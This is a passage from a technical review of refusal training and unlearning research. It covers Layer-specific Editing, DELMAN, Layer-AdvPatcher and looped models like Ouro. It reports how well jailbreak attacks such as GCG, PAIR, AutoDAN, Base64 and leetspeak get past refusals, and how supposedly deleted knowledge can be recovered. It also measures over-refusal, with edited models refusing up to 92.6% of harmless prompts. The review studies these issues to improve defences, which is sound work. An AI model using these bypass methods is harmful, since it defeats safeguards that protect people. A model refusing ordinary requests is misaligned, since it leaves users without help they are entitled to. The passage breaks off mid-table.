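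The edits severely damaged similar information that the models were supposed to keep. The edited models could produce only about 20% of the other email addresses and at most 4% of the other social security numbers, yet their MMLU scores stayed within 0.1 points of the original model's. Head Projection did better on GPT-J, where it scored 80 and 83 and preserved 76% of the other email addresses. Ashuach and colleagues were comparing these defences with their own method, but they tuned the settings of each. The equivalent risk in refusal training is over-refusal that general benchmarks don't detect.

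### Whether newer methods remove the knowledge

Recent studies still find supposedly forgotten knowledge in the middle layers. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that simple linear probes could still decode it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 public models trained to forget a set of fictitious authors. The study used a version of the logit lens that also estimates how the later layers would change the hidden state. It checked whether a forgotten author's name appeared among the lens's top ten tokens when the model did not write it.

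In 85% of the models, the names appeared more often than in a model that had never seen those authors. On a scale where that model scores 0 and the original model scores 1, the median was 0.69. But the median was 0 for models trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which teaches a model to avoid the unwanted answers.

Song and colleagues then trained models to lower this score directly. The strongest penalty cut the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the knowledge became easier to restore. Further fine-tuning on some of the forgotten authors brought back 39% of the facts about the others, up from 28%. An independent measure hardly changed. It comes from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) and tests how much knowledge can be recovered by copying hidden states between models. The training had apparently made the names harder to detect with one readout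 without removing the knowledge.

An obvious remedy is to keep changing the readout. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, did this with PARS, which trains decoders to recover the forgotten text from four layers and trains the model to defeat them:

$$\min_\theta\; F(\theta) + \alpha K(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\min_{\phi_\ell} E_\ell(\theta, \phi_\ell)$$

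Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $F$ is the ordinary forgetting loss, $K$ is the loss on material to keep, and $E_\ell$ is the error of decoder $\phi_\ell$ in reproducing the forgotten text from layer $\ell$. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. PARS adds its middle-layer term to NPO, so comparing it with plain NPO shows what the term contributes.

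The term helped on news articles with Llama-2-7B. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten articles, the score for verbatim recall was 26.8 with PARS and 41.5 with NPO. PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 on the fictitious authors with a 1-billion-parameter model after the same kind of attack. Song and colleagues also used fictitious authors, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

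Reisizadeh and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, searching for a string of tokens that, when added to a question, makes the model reveal forgotten answers. The overlap between the model's replies and the forgotten answers was 0.113 with NPO and 0.093 with PARS on the news articles, and 0.219 and 0.198 on the authors. These gains are small, and PARS took two hours longer to train than NPO, which took one or two hours. On the material to keep, PARS performed about as well as NPO for the news articles and better for the authors.

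### Deleting an answer and refusing to give it

Deletion requires the answer to be missing from every readout, whereas refusal only requires the model to output "Sorry", even if the answer is the second most likely continuation. A model that refuses at every depth could therefore still fail Patil, Hase and Bansal's test, because their attacker gets 20 guesses.

Training a model to decline can leave the answer easier to recover than other edits do. When Patil, Hase and Bansal changed the target from "dummy" to "I don't know", the Head Projection attack recovered 55% of facts from GPT-J, up from 37%. Song and colleagues found that models fine-tuned directly on "I don't know" answers had a median score of 1.00, meaning that forgotten names were as easy to find as before the training. Neither test applied the "I don't know" loss to middle layers.

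*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) notes that refusal preserves a model's general abilities better than deletion does and avoids the gibberish that deletion can cause, though the knowledge stays available to new attacks. Refusal also depends on some information that a thorough deletion might remove, such as what makes a request dangerous. Refusal that never failed would protect as well as deletion against someone who sees only the model's replies, but not against someone who has the weights.

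Refusal training is also broader than deleting a fact. Each of the 2023 edits concerned one question with a one-word answer, which a loss can target precisely. For example, *TULIP* (2026) finds the layer where the answer emerges for each prompt and makes the hidden state there perpendicular to the answer's row of the output matrix. Harmful help has no single word to suppress, and refusal training has to cover requests that its developers never wrote down. But refusal training also uses many different prompts, so it may be more robust to rewording than an edit based on one question.

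## Layer-specific Editing: training the last layers' readouts to refuse

Deleting knowledge from a model's layers had proved difficult, so Zhao and colleagues left harmful knowledge in place and trained models to refuse at several readouts. Their method, Layer-specific Editing (LED), is probably the most direct test of intermediate-layer refusal training in an ordinary language model. LED changes the weights of the "edited layers" and computes its loss on the readouts of the "target layers". Zhao and colleagues tested it on Llama2-7B, which already refused undisguised harmful requests, and on Mistral-7B, which answered about two thirds of them.

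### How LED chooses its layers

Both models have 32 layers, which Zhao and colleagues number from 0 to 31. Later papers related to LED also count from zero. To choose which layers to edit, they deleted runs of consecutive layers and checked whether the shortened model still refused. They tried every starting point after layer 0 and removed up to half the model. Each time a shortened model gave a harmful answer, they added one to the count for every layer deleted from it. They called the layers with the highest counts across all prompts the "safety layers".

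In four models tested on 100 AdvBench prompts, the safety layers were mostly early layers. For example, Llama2-7B explained how to siphon petrol after layers 3 to 5 were removed. Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B often answer harmful requests even with no layers removed, so the researchers added a system prompt asking for safe answers. Some of the safety layers in these two models may therefore be layers they need to follow a system prompt.

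Deleting a layer can show that refusal depends on it, but not that the layer decides whether to refuse. The model also needs its early layers to understand the request. After losing layers 2 and 3, Llama2-13B answered a question about hiding a corpse with steps for laundering money, and the researchers counted this as a successful attack. (It may be a copying error, since the same text appears beside another request.)

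To choose the target layers, Zhao and colleagues applied the logit lens to jailbreak prompts that had worked. Let $t$ be the token that the model produced in its harmful answer, such as "Sure", and let $v_\ell(t)$ be that token's score at layer $\ell$. The toxic score is

$$T(h_\ell) = \frac{v_\ell(t)}{\max_u v_\ell(u)}$$

In the paper's example, a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, so its toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Layers whose average toxic score is above 0.5 become targets.

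They call these values logits, but the ratio only makes sense for probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the ratio without changing the model's predictions. Logits of 10 and 5 give a toxic score of 0.5, even though the first token is about 148 times as likely as the second. The algorithm in their appendix follows a different rule and selects layers where the best refusal token scores less than half as much as the top token. A layer whose top token is "the" would pass that test even though "the" indicates neither refusal nor compliance, so most early layers would probably qualify.

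In both models, the target layers were the last three: 29, 30 and 31. Layer 31's readout is the model's ordinary output, which output-only training would also score. LED therefore adds only the readouts at layers 29 and 30, and does not test refusal in the middle of the network.

Zhao and colleagues had some reason to target the middle layers. They took 50 jailbreak prompts and changed a few tokens in each to make two other versions, a plainly harmful one that the model refused and a harmless one (for example, by replacing "bomb" with "book"). From about layer 11 onwards, the hidden states for the harmless prompts differed clearly from those for the other two versions. But the hidden states for the jailbreak and plainly harmful prompts stayed similar through the middle layers and separated only in the late ones. If jailbreaks mostly interfere with late layers, the middle layers may still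 hold the information needed for a refusal.

### The loss and the update

For each target layer $\ell$, LED computes the ordinary refusal loss $R_\ell$, the negative log-probability of a written refusal, from that layer's readout. It goes through the target layers one at a time, uses each one's loss to compute an update for every edited layer, and adds each update to the weights of the corresponding edited layer. Zhao and colleagues give no formula for the update, and they describe LED as both model editing and fine-tuning.

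The edited layers are 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Mistral-7B, and 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Llama2-7B. The researchers chose the early layers using the pruning test and added the middle ones to involve more of the network in refusing. Everything after layer 15 stays frozen, so the edited layers have to produce hidden states that the later layers turn into a refusal. Training cannot change the later layers' weights to cancel the refusal, but these layers could still contribute less to it in response to the new hidden states.

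The loss has no term for harmless prompts, and all the training pairs came from 200 harmful prompts in a 2023 competition on detecting hidden flaws in models. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the model for refusing everything. LED relies on changing only six or eight layers to keep the model useful.

### Results on jailbreaks absent from the training pairs

Zhao and colleagues tested the edited models on AdvBench requests altered by five attacks. GCG appends a string of tokens found by a gradient-based search, and AutoDAN searches for jailbreaks that read more naturally. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it works. GPTFuzzer varies jailbreak templates that people wrote, and DeepInception hides the request inside imagined scenes and characters. The table shows the attack success rates for the edited models and for LoRA adapters trained on the same data with the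 loss on the final output alone.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral, LoRA | Mistral, LED | Llama2-7B | Llama2, LoRA | Llama2, LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 64.8% | 32.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 100% | 34.2% | 10.9% | 43.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 85.0% | 34.6% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 58.8% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 100% | 39.6% | 13.4% | 23.5% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
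| DeepInception | 100% | 71.0% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

These are large reductions, and the training pairs contained no jailbreaks. LED also did somewhat better on Mistral than SafeDecoding, a defence that raises the probability of refusal words while the model writes. The five attacks' average success rate was 11.3% with LED and 15.8% with SafeDecoding.

The researchers used 500 jailbreak prompts to choose the target layers, so their claim that LED needs no adversarial examples is not quite right. This probably gave LED little unfair advantage, since the prompts determined only three layer numbers, which were the same for both models. The choice of edited layers is more concerning, because the researchers compared several sets of edited layers on four of the five attacks they report and mention no separate attacks for making that choice.

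A bigger weakness is that Zhao and colleagues do not test LED against adaptive attacks, although they point out that such attacks may overcome earlier defences. They also do not say whether the attackers searched for new prompts against the edited models or reused prompts that had worked on the originals. Reused prompts would be a much easier test, because a string that GCG has tuned to one set of weights may stop working after any change to those weights. LED also discards its extra readouts after training, so a new attack would need to defeat only the last layer's readout.

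The edited Mistral model also identified more successful attacks when judging the original model's replies than the original model did when judging its own. The researchers did not check how often the edited model labeled harmless replies as harmful.

The editing lowered benchmark scores only slightly. On MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade multi-turn conversations out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama2's from 6.55 to 6.48. On Just-Eval, which grades qualities such as clarity and depth from 1 to 5, Mistral's average fell from 3.44 to 3.28 and Llama2's stayed at 3.17. Neither benchmark concentrates on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the researchers did not run a test that does, such as XSTest. This is an important omission because the method trains only on refusals.

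### Which part of LED did the work

Zhao and colleagues varied the edited layers in Mistral-7B and kept the rest of the method the same:

| Edited layers | DeepInception | GPTFuzzer | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 39.9% | 13.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 43.0% | 15.0% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 96.2% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 7.04 |
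| 2 to 9 | 13.4% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 5.0% | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 (LED) | 13.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% | 7.08 |
| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 32.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% | 13.4% | 6.78 |

Editing layers 2 to 9 gave the lowest success rates on three of the four attacks but also the lowest MT-Bench score. The researchers think the score was low because the model refused too many harmless questions that look harmful. This is plausible, but they don't report how often the model refused such questions.

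Layer 13 was not one of Mistral's top safety layers, yet editing it alone cut PAIR's success rate from 85% to 19% and lowered the MT-Bench score less than editing layer 4 did. The pruning step, which finds the layers that refusal depends on, may therefore be unnecessary for choosing where to edit. Layer 26 was a poor choice, perhaps because the model's representations of jailbreak prompts no longer closely resemble those of harmful prompts by that depth. Editing layers 26 to 28 along with the five early layers gave worse protection than editing layer 4 alone, except against DeepInception, so the effects of editing several layers do not simply add up.

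All these versions used the same three target layers. The table is good evidence that it matters which weights change, but it doesn't show whether scoring extra readouts helps.

The LoRA comparison does not settle this either. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LED may do better because it trains several readouts to refuse, while LoRA trains only the final output. But the methods also differ in other ways. LoRA made low-rank changes to the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, whereas LED changed the weights of eight layers directly. LED also took 6.2 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.5 hours for LoRA.

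They tried to make the comparison fairer by limiting LoRA to the safety layers, but this barely helped except against GPTFuzzer. The limited version apparently left out layers 13 to 15, so it did not cover all the layers LED edited. More training data helped considerably, but LoRA still did worse than LED.

The LoRA model also looks undertrained. It still answered 32.1% of plain harmful requests, while the output-only training in Xue and colleagues' experiments cut attack success to 8% or less. Much of LED's lead may come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

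The decisive test of whether the two extra readouts help would be to score only layer 31 and keep LED's edited layers, data, update method and training time the same. Zhao and colleagues did not run this experiment or vary the target layers in any other way, so the extra readouts may have contributed nothing.

### A re-test with a much higher cost

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested LED again, as a baseline for a new method. The original paper links to code for LED, but Wang and colleagues found no official code, so they wrote their own version from the description. They kept the same target layers and trained on 200 HarmBench requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4. They edited the original six layers in Llama2-7B, and layers 9 to 11 and 13 to 15 in Vicuna-7B. They tested the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks on HarmBench and three other sets of harmful requests.

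| Defence | Vicuna-7B, average attack success | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Llama2-7B, average attack success | Llama2-7B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 6.77 | 23.2% | 6.89 |
| LoRA | 23.2% | 5.64 | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7% | 6.61 | 1.2% | 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 2.6% | 5.80 |
| DELMAN | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.1% | 6.31 |

LED again protected much better than LoRA trained on the same data, which makes the original safety result more credible. The protection also mostly carried over to new requests. For Vicuna, the average attack success rate was 6.8% over eight of the nine combinations of attack and unfamiliar dataset, close to the 6.0% on HarmBench. The exception was GCG on JailbreakBench, which succeeded 34% of the time. Wang and colleagues say that LED struggles on datasets it was not trained on, but for Vicuna they base this largely on that one result.

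The models' performance fell far more than in the original experiments. Vicuna lost almost half its MT-Bench score and Llama2 lost about a sixth. Vicuna's scores on seven more specialised tasks fell only slightly after LED. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to MT-Bench's use of conversations with several turns. The other tasks may also detect damage poorly. The unedited Vicuna scored 98% on GSM8K, compared with the 70% that Li and Harris measured for the newer Llama-3-8B, so the marking was probably lenient.

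The two sets of results are hard to reconcile because the re-test used a different training set and fine-tuned for one epoch. For Vicuna, it also used a different model and edited different layers. Wang and colleagues had less reason than LED's inventors to find settings that suited it. Still, the re-test suggests that LED's side effects are small only under some settings, which would not be surprising for a loss that includes no harmless prompts.

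DELMAN itself offers indirect evidence about the extra readouts. It uses GPT-4 to pick out the harmful word in each request, such as "bomb", and then looks for a vector $v$ that makes the model refuse when it replaces the output of the feed-forward network in layer 8:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \left[-\log P_v(y \mid x) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_v(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right]$$

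Here $P$ is the original model and $P_v$ is the model with the replacement. The harmful request is $x$, and $y$ is a fixed refusal sentence. The second term, with $\lambda = 0.0625$, keeps the model's response to a harmless question $x'$, such as "What is a bomb?", close to the original. DELMAN then changes weights in layers 7 and 8 so that the harmful word leads to the vector it found.

Wang and colleagues list layer 31 as the only loss layer, so DELMAN trains refusals only through the last layer's readout. It still protected both models slightly better than LED and lowered their MT-Bench scores less. This shows that editing early layers can work well without extra readouts. It doesn't show that extra readouts are useless, because DELMAN also differs from LED in many other ways, including its term for harmless questions.

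### Using readouts only to find layers

Layer-AdvPatcher also uses middle and late readouts to look for trouble, but it does not train them to refuse. Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*. Their toxic score adds up the probabilities of ten agreeable words, including "sure", "yes" and "happy":

$$S(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{a \in A} p_\ell(a \mid x_j)$$

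where $A$ is the set of words and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are harmful prompts. The score spiked at layer 28 in Mistral-7B and at layers 21 to 24 in Llama2-7B. The method is meant to edit the highest-scoring layer and its neighbours, but Ouyang and colleagues edited layers 29 and 30 in Mistral and 30 and 31 in Llama2. Counting from one might explain the mismatch for Mistral, but not for Llama2.

Before repairing a model, they make it worse. They fine-tune the most toxic layer to give harmful answers, delete about a tenth of the tokens from each harmful prompt, and collect what the model writes. Even when a prompt about hacking a government database has lost the word "hacking", the model supplies a plan. They then train the selected layers of the original model on this collection with the loss

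$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{harm}} + \lambda L_{\text{random}} + \beta K$$

Minimising the first term makes the harmful answers less likely. $L_{\text{random}}$ trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated, harmless text, and $K$ keeps its output on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. All three terms are computed from the final output, so the method is output-only training applied to a few late layers.

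The results depend on the measure. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers, graded by a language model from 1 to 5, with the attack success rate in brackets. HEx-PHI is another set of plain harmful requests.

| Test | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama2 before | Llama2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain requests | 3.14 (5.8%) | 2.43 (7.7%) | 1.00 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) |
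| HEx-PHI, plain requests | 3.00 (17.2%) | 2.59 (23.8%) | 1.18 (0.7%) | 1.17 (1.4%) |
| GCG | 3.88 (41.4%) | 3.22 (58.7%) | 2.00 (14.4%) | 1.82 (13.5%) |
| PAIR | 4.42 (62.5%) | 3.65 (75.0%) | 1.95 (38.6%) | 1.75 (34.1%) |
| DeepInception | 4.22 (100%) | 4.26 (98.0%) | 3.10 (62.0%) | 3.26 (70.0%) |

In four of the five tests, Mistral's answers became less harmful on average, but the attack success rate rose. One likely reason is that the loss doesn't train the model to refuse, so its harmless nonsense would count as a successful attack if success is judged by the absence of refusal phrases. Even measured by harmfulness, the improvement was modest, and DeepInception worked about as well as before. Requests written in Base64 or in "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, still succeeded at least 92% of the time on both models.

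The edit did little harm to the models' ordinary abilities. Mistral's MMLU score went from 49.27 to 49.66 and its Just-Eval average from 4.54 to 4.53, while Llama2's Just-Eval average rose from 4.44 to 4.51. Ouyang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, though a method that doesn't teach refusal is less likely to cause it.

In the re-test, Layer-AdvPatcher gives much less protection than LED and has much smaller side effects. LED's refusal loss on several readouts could explain the difference, but so could the location of the edits, equally well. Zhao and colleagues found that editing layer 26 did little for Mistral, and Layer-AdvPatcher edits even later layers. Ouyang and colleagues also found that changing all the weights in a late layer gave worse protection than changing only some of its attention and normalisation weights.

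### Do safety layers exist?

Several 2026 papers disagree with LED about where in a model refusal is located. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, by Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, using one pair based on Qwen2 and one based on Llama 3.1. It then counted refusals on prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. On 100 such prompts with the Qwen2 pair, copying the first five layers produced 8 refusals, copying all the attention weights also produced 8, and copying the feed-forward networks of every layer produced 61.

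When they copied the feed-forward networks four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 produced the most refusals. This block also came first in all six of their searches for the best combination of blocks. The evidence for this location is weaker than it looks, though. Layers 8 to 11 won two of the six searches only on a tie-break, and in one of those no block had produced any refusals. On the 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, against 11 for layers 20 to 23.

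Zong and colleagues also found that copying the feed-forward networks transferred over-refusal along with refusal. The model that received all of them refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. On a smaller test with 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, copying all but those in the first four layers raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19 to 24 and lowered refusals of harmless ones from 11 to 9. They recommend spreading safety more redundantly through the network, which is close to the aim of intermediate-layer refusal training, but they did not test a way to do it.

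*AnchorRep* (2026), citing earlier work, likewise places safety-related features about 40–60% of the way through a model and assigns the first 30% to words and grammar. LED's safety layers in Mistral, 2 to 6, are well within that first 30%. *AnchorRep* also reports that a different defence made Mistral-7B unusable when applied 43–47% of the way through and left it open to attack when applied later. LED edits layers at nearly the same depth in Mistral without obvious damage, so the right place to intervene seems to depend on the intervention.

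These findings may be consistent with the pruning results. Deleting a layer tests whether refusal depends on it, while copying a layer's weights tests how much of safety training's effect those weights contain. A model could need layer 4 to interpret a request even if safety training had hardly changed that layer. This would explain why deleting early layers stops refusal but copying them does little to create it.

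A more basic problem is that the parts identified as safety-related change with the prompts used to find them. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran each of four published methods for finding safety-related parts of a model on ten datasets of harmful requests. For each method, they divided the number of parts found with every dataset by the number found with at least one, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. The scores fell further after the researchers removed parts that the model also uses for ordinary requests.

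Ten-way agreement is a strict standard, and some of these scores are far above chance. For example, the most important 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B had an overlap of 0.29, while random choices of 1% would barely overlap. The methods probably find something stable, but much of what each one finds is specific to one dataset. Li and colleagues did not test LED's pruning search. They did try SafeLayer, another method that looks for a run of consecutive safety layers, and could not reproduce its results on any of four models.

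Even a correctly identified layer may be a poor place to build a defence. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) fine-tuned six safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, which nearly eliminated their refusals. Copying the original model's hidden states into the fine-tuned model at a certain middle depth restored refusal. But repeating the fine-tuning with every layer up to that depth frozen still reduced refusal almost to zero in all six models, because the fine-tuning worked through the unfrozen layers. Freezing the safety layers that SafeLayer identified protected refusal no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

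With only five harmful examples, freezing kept refusal near its normal level in Llama-3.1-8B, so it may help when a little harmful data gets into training by accident. Lee and colleagues studied attackers who change a model's weights, whereas LED was tested against jailbreak prompts. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether LED's refusals survive further fine-tuning, and an attacker with the weights could leave the edited layers unchanged and train the others.

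## Refusal training at random depths in models that reuse their layers

The LED experiments did not vary which readouts were scored, so they could not show whether scoring extra readouts helped. Azizi and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same model on the same refusals and changing only the depth at which they computed the loss. Their models pass text through the same layers several times, and the operator chooses how many. Early readouts matter more in these models than in ordinary ones, because an operator who wants to save money can use one as the output.

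### One block, used several times

An ordinary transformer uses each of its layers once. A recurrent-depth model applies one block of layers, $f$, over and over:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x), \qquad k = 0, \dots, r-1$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_k$ is the hidden state after $k$ passes, or loops, and $r$ is the total number of loops. The output step turns $h_r$ into next-token probabilities. Because every loop uses the same weights, the operator can choose $r$ at run time without altering the model. Two loops take about half as much compute as four.

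Most of the experiments used Ouro, a family of models introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Ouro runs its whole stack of layers repeatedly, normally four times. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48. Each size also comes in a "Thinking" version, which had extra training on worked reasoning and writes out reasoning steps before it answers.

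Ouro has an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each loop the probability $\lambda_k$ that the model should stop there. The probability that it stops at loop $k$ and not before is

$$g_k = \lambda_k \prod_{j<k} (1-\lambda_j)$$

and the last loop takes whatever probability is left. During pretraining, Zhu and colleagues computed a next-word loss at every loop and weighted it by $g_k$. They added a term that stopped the gate from putting all its weight on the last loop.

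The other model, Huginn-0125, has 3.5 billion parameters and comes from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). It has two entry layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two exit layers. With 32 loops, a token passes through 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random throughout pretraining, averaging about 32.

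Both families therefore learned to predict text at several depths before any refusal training. In an ordinary model, the logit lens often produces nonsense at early layers, so a refusal loss there would first have to train those layers to produce sensible words, which Ouro's early readouts already do.

Because Ouro's four loops share weights, a loss on the first loop also changes the other three, whereas a loss on an early readout in an ordinary model cannot change the later layers. A refusal learned at one depth, and any damage done by the training there, can therefore easily spread to the other depths.

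### What fewer loops do to refusal

Azizi and colleagues gave each model 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and had another model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, judge the answers. Their main measure besides the refusal gap is harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that get real, on-topic help. They first threw out broken answers, identified by repeated words or phrases. In one such answer, about evading plagiarism detectors, the model wrote ".com" more than 180 times in a row.

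The table shows the two Thinking models. Refusal gaps are in percentage points.

| Loops | 1.4B: harmful compliance | 1.4B: refusal gap | 1.4B: GSM8K | 2.6B: harmful compliance | 2.6B: refusal gap | 2.6B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 13.3 | 30.8% | 34.4% | 46.3 | 51.7% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 64.4 | 69.2% | 5.4% | 80.1 | 78.3% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 78.5 | 79.2% | 3.8% | 81.5 | 78.3% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 82.7 | 77.5% | 3.5% | 83.4 | 80.0% |

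At two loops instead of four, the smaller model kept 89% of its accuracy on school maths, but its harmful answers rose from 10 out of 260 to 53 out of 258. An operator who tested only the maths would probably miss this increase. The larger model was almost as safe at two loops as at four and became much less safe only at one. A larger judge counted fewer harmful answers, but the pattern was the same.

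Azizi and colleagues say that refusal disappears sooner than any other ability they measured. That claim depends on GSM8K being an easy test. On problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, Zhu and colleagues found that the same 1.4B model scored 46.3% with four loops and 25.0% with two. With two loops, it therefore kept 54% of its score on hard maths but 78% of its refusal gap. The evidence from GSM8K is also fairly weak. At one loop, all three models in the main comparison lost a larger share of their refusal gap than of their accuracy, but the difference was statistically clear in only one.

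Zhu and colleagues had already used HEx-PHI to measure safety at different loop counts, although Azizi and colleagues write that no earlier work had done so. Harmfulness fell as Zhu and colleagues raised the number of loops from one to eight.

### Why the shortened model stops refusing

Probes suggest that a model can detect a harmful request after one loop, which counts against late detection as an explanation. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four.

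The refusal direction changed much more. Azizi and colleagues computed it after each loop and compared it with the direction after the last loop. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. After one loop, the similarity was 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. They conclude that the shortened model detects harm but does not yet represent it along the direction that produces a refusal.

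Removing the refusal direction from the hidden states at full depth cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13%. It had much less effect on the Thinking models, whose refusals fell from 98% to 75% and from 95% to 89%. Refusal in those models must therefore depend on other things as well.

Adding the full-depth direction back at one loop substantially increased the refusal gap in only one of the three models, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. In that model, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 32% to 91% and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 49% to 69%, which moved the gap from −17 points to +22. Adding a random vector of the same length moved it only to −5. In the other two models, the full-depth direction raised both kinds of refusal by similar amounts, so the gap barely changed.

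The explanation fits the 2.6B model, whose direction settled earliest and which kept the most refusal, but it does not account for the difference between the two smaller models. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's direction was slightly closer to its final position than Ouro-1.4B's, yet at one loop it kept only 16% of its refusal gap, while Ouro-1.4B kept 36%.

Azizi and colleagues also looked for a fix that needs no training. The exit gate might have helped if it gave harmful prompts more loops, but the average difference was never more than 0.06 of a loop. They conclude that the gate does not solve the problem, but their figures for Ouro-1.4B are more encouraging. With the gate set to stop early, that model used 1.85 loops on average and had a refusal gap of 70.3 points, almost the same as the 71.2 at full depth. Stopping every prompt at a fixed depth with the same average number of loops would have given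 a gap of about 46.6 points. The gate had no such benefit in the two Thinking models, and it is unclear why it helped Ouro-1.4B.

### Three losses with everything else fixed

For the training experiment, Azizi and colleagues added LoRA adapters to Ouro-1.4B. The data consisted of 1,200 harmful prompts with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions with answers, and 600 GSM8K training problems with worked solutions. The maths was there to keep the model writing answers of normal length. The adapters had the same size, data and training schedule. They differed only in the loss, where $R_k$ is the usual loss on the target answer, computed from the readout after loop $k$:

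- The last-loop loss is $R_4$, which is output-only training.
- The exit-gate mixture combines all four loops, weighted by the gate's probabilities $g_k$.
- The random-loop loss picks one loop for each training example, with equal chances, and uses that loop's $R_k$.

Averaged over the random choice, the random-loop loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_k] = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} R_k$$

Refusal training at random depths uses a multi-depth loss with equal weights, except that each example contributes at only one depth. It also resembles the pretraining method of Geiping and colleagues, but uses refusals and ordinary answers instead of web text.

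| Loops | Training | Harmful compliance | Refusals of harmless prompts | Refusal gap | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 27.0% | 40.0% | 26.4 | 43.3% |
| 1 | Last loop | 0.9% | 86.5% | 11.8 | 31.7% |
| 1 | Exit-gate mixture | 0.9% | 92.6% | 6.6 | 31.7% |
| 1 | Random loop | 0.8% | 58.5% | 39.9 | 30.0% |
| 2 | None | 23.6% | 15.1% | 56.5 | 70.0% |
| 2 | Last loop | 1.2% | 44.9% | 53.9 | 61.7% |
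| 2 | Exit-gate mixture | 1.2% | 37.3% | 61.2 | 67.5% |
| 2 | Random loop | 1.2% | 27.5% | 70.1 | 66.7% |
| 4 | None | 7.9% | 15.0% | 73.7 | 78.3% |
| 4 | Last loop | 0.4% | 23.6% | 74.1 | 80.0% |
| 4 | Exit-gate mixture | 1.2% | 23.6% | 73.7 | 84.2% |
| 4 | Random loop | 1.5% | 17.6% | 79.7 | 78.3% |

At one loop, the last-loop adapter gave harmful help on less than 1% of harmful prompts, the same as the other two adapters. This is the most surprising result, because the last-loop adapter's training never scored the one-loop readout. Refusal apparently spread to the earlier loops, which is plausible because all the loops share their weights.

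The ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones did not transfer across depths. At one loop, the last-loop adapter refused 86.5% of harmless prompts and the exit-gate adapter refused 92.6%, so both were nearly useless. The random-loop adapter refused 58.5%. The exit-gate mixture may have done badly because the gate gives more weight to later loops, with an average cumulative probability of stopping that did not reach one half until the third loop.

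Scoring the early readouts made the shortened model refuse fewer harmless requests, without increasing its refusals of harmful ones. This is probably because the random-loop loss applied to the whole training set, including the 1,200 harmless examples, and so taught the first loop to answer as well as to refuse. If so, scoring refusals only at the last loop and harmless answers at random loops might work just as well, but Azizi and colleagues did not try this. They found that adding 700 harmless examples to the random-loop training reduced one-loop refusals of harmless prompts a little further, from 49.5% to between 42.5% and 46.5%. They apparently counted these refusals before removing broken answers.

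For the last-loop and random-loop adapters, the table gives the average refusal gap over three training runs each, with different random seeds, and the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Loops | Last-loop loss | Random-loop loss |
|---|---|---|
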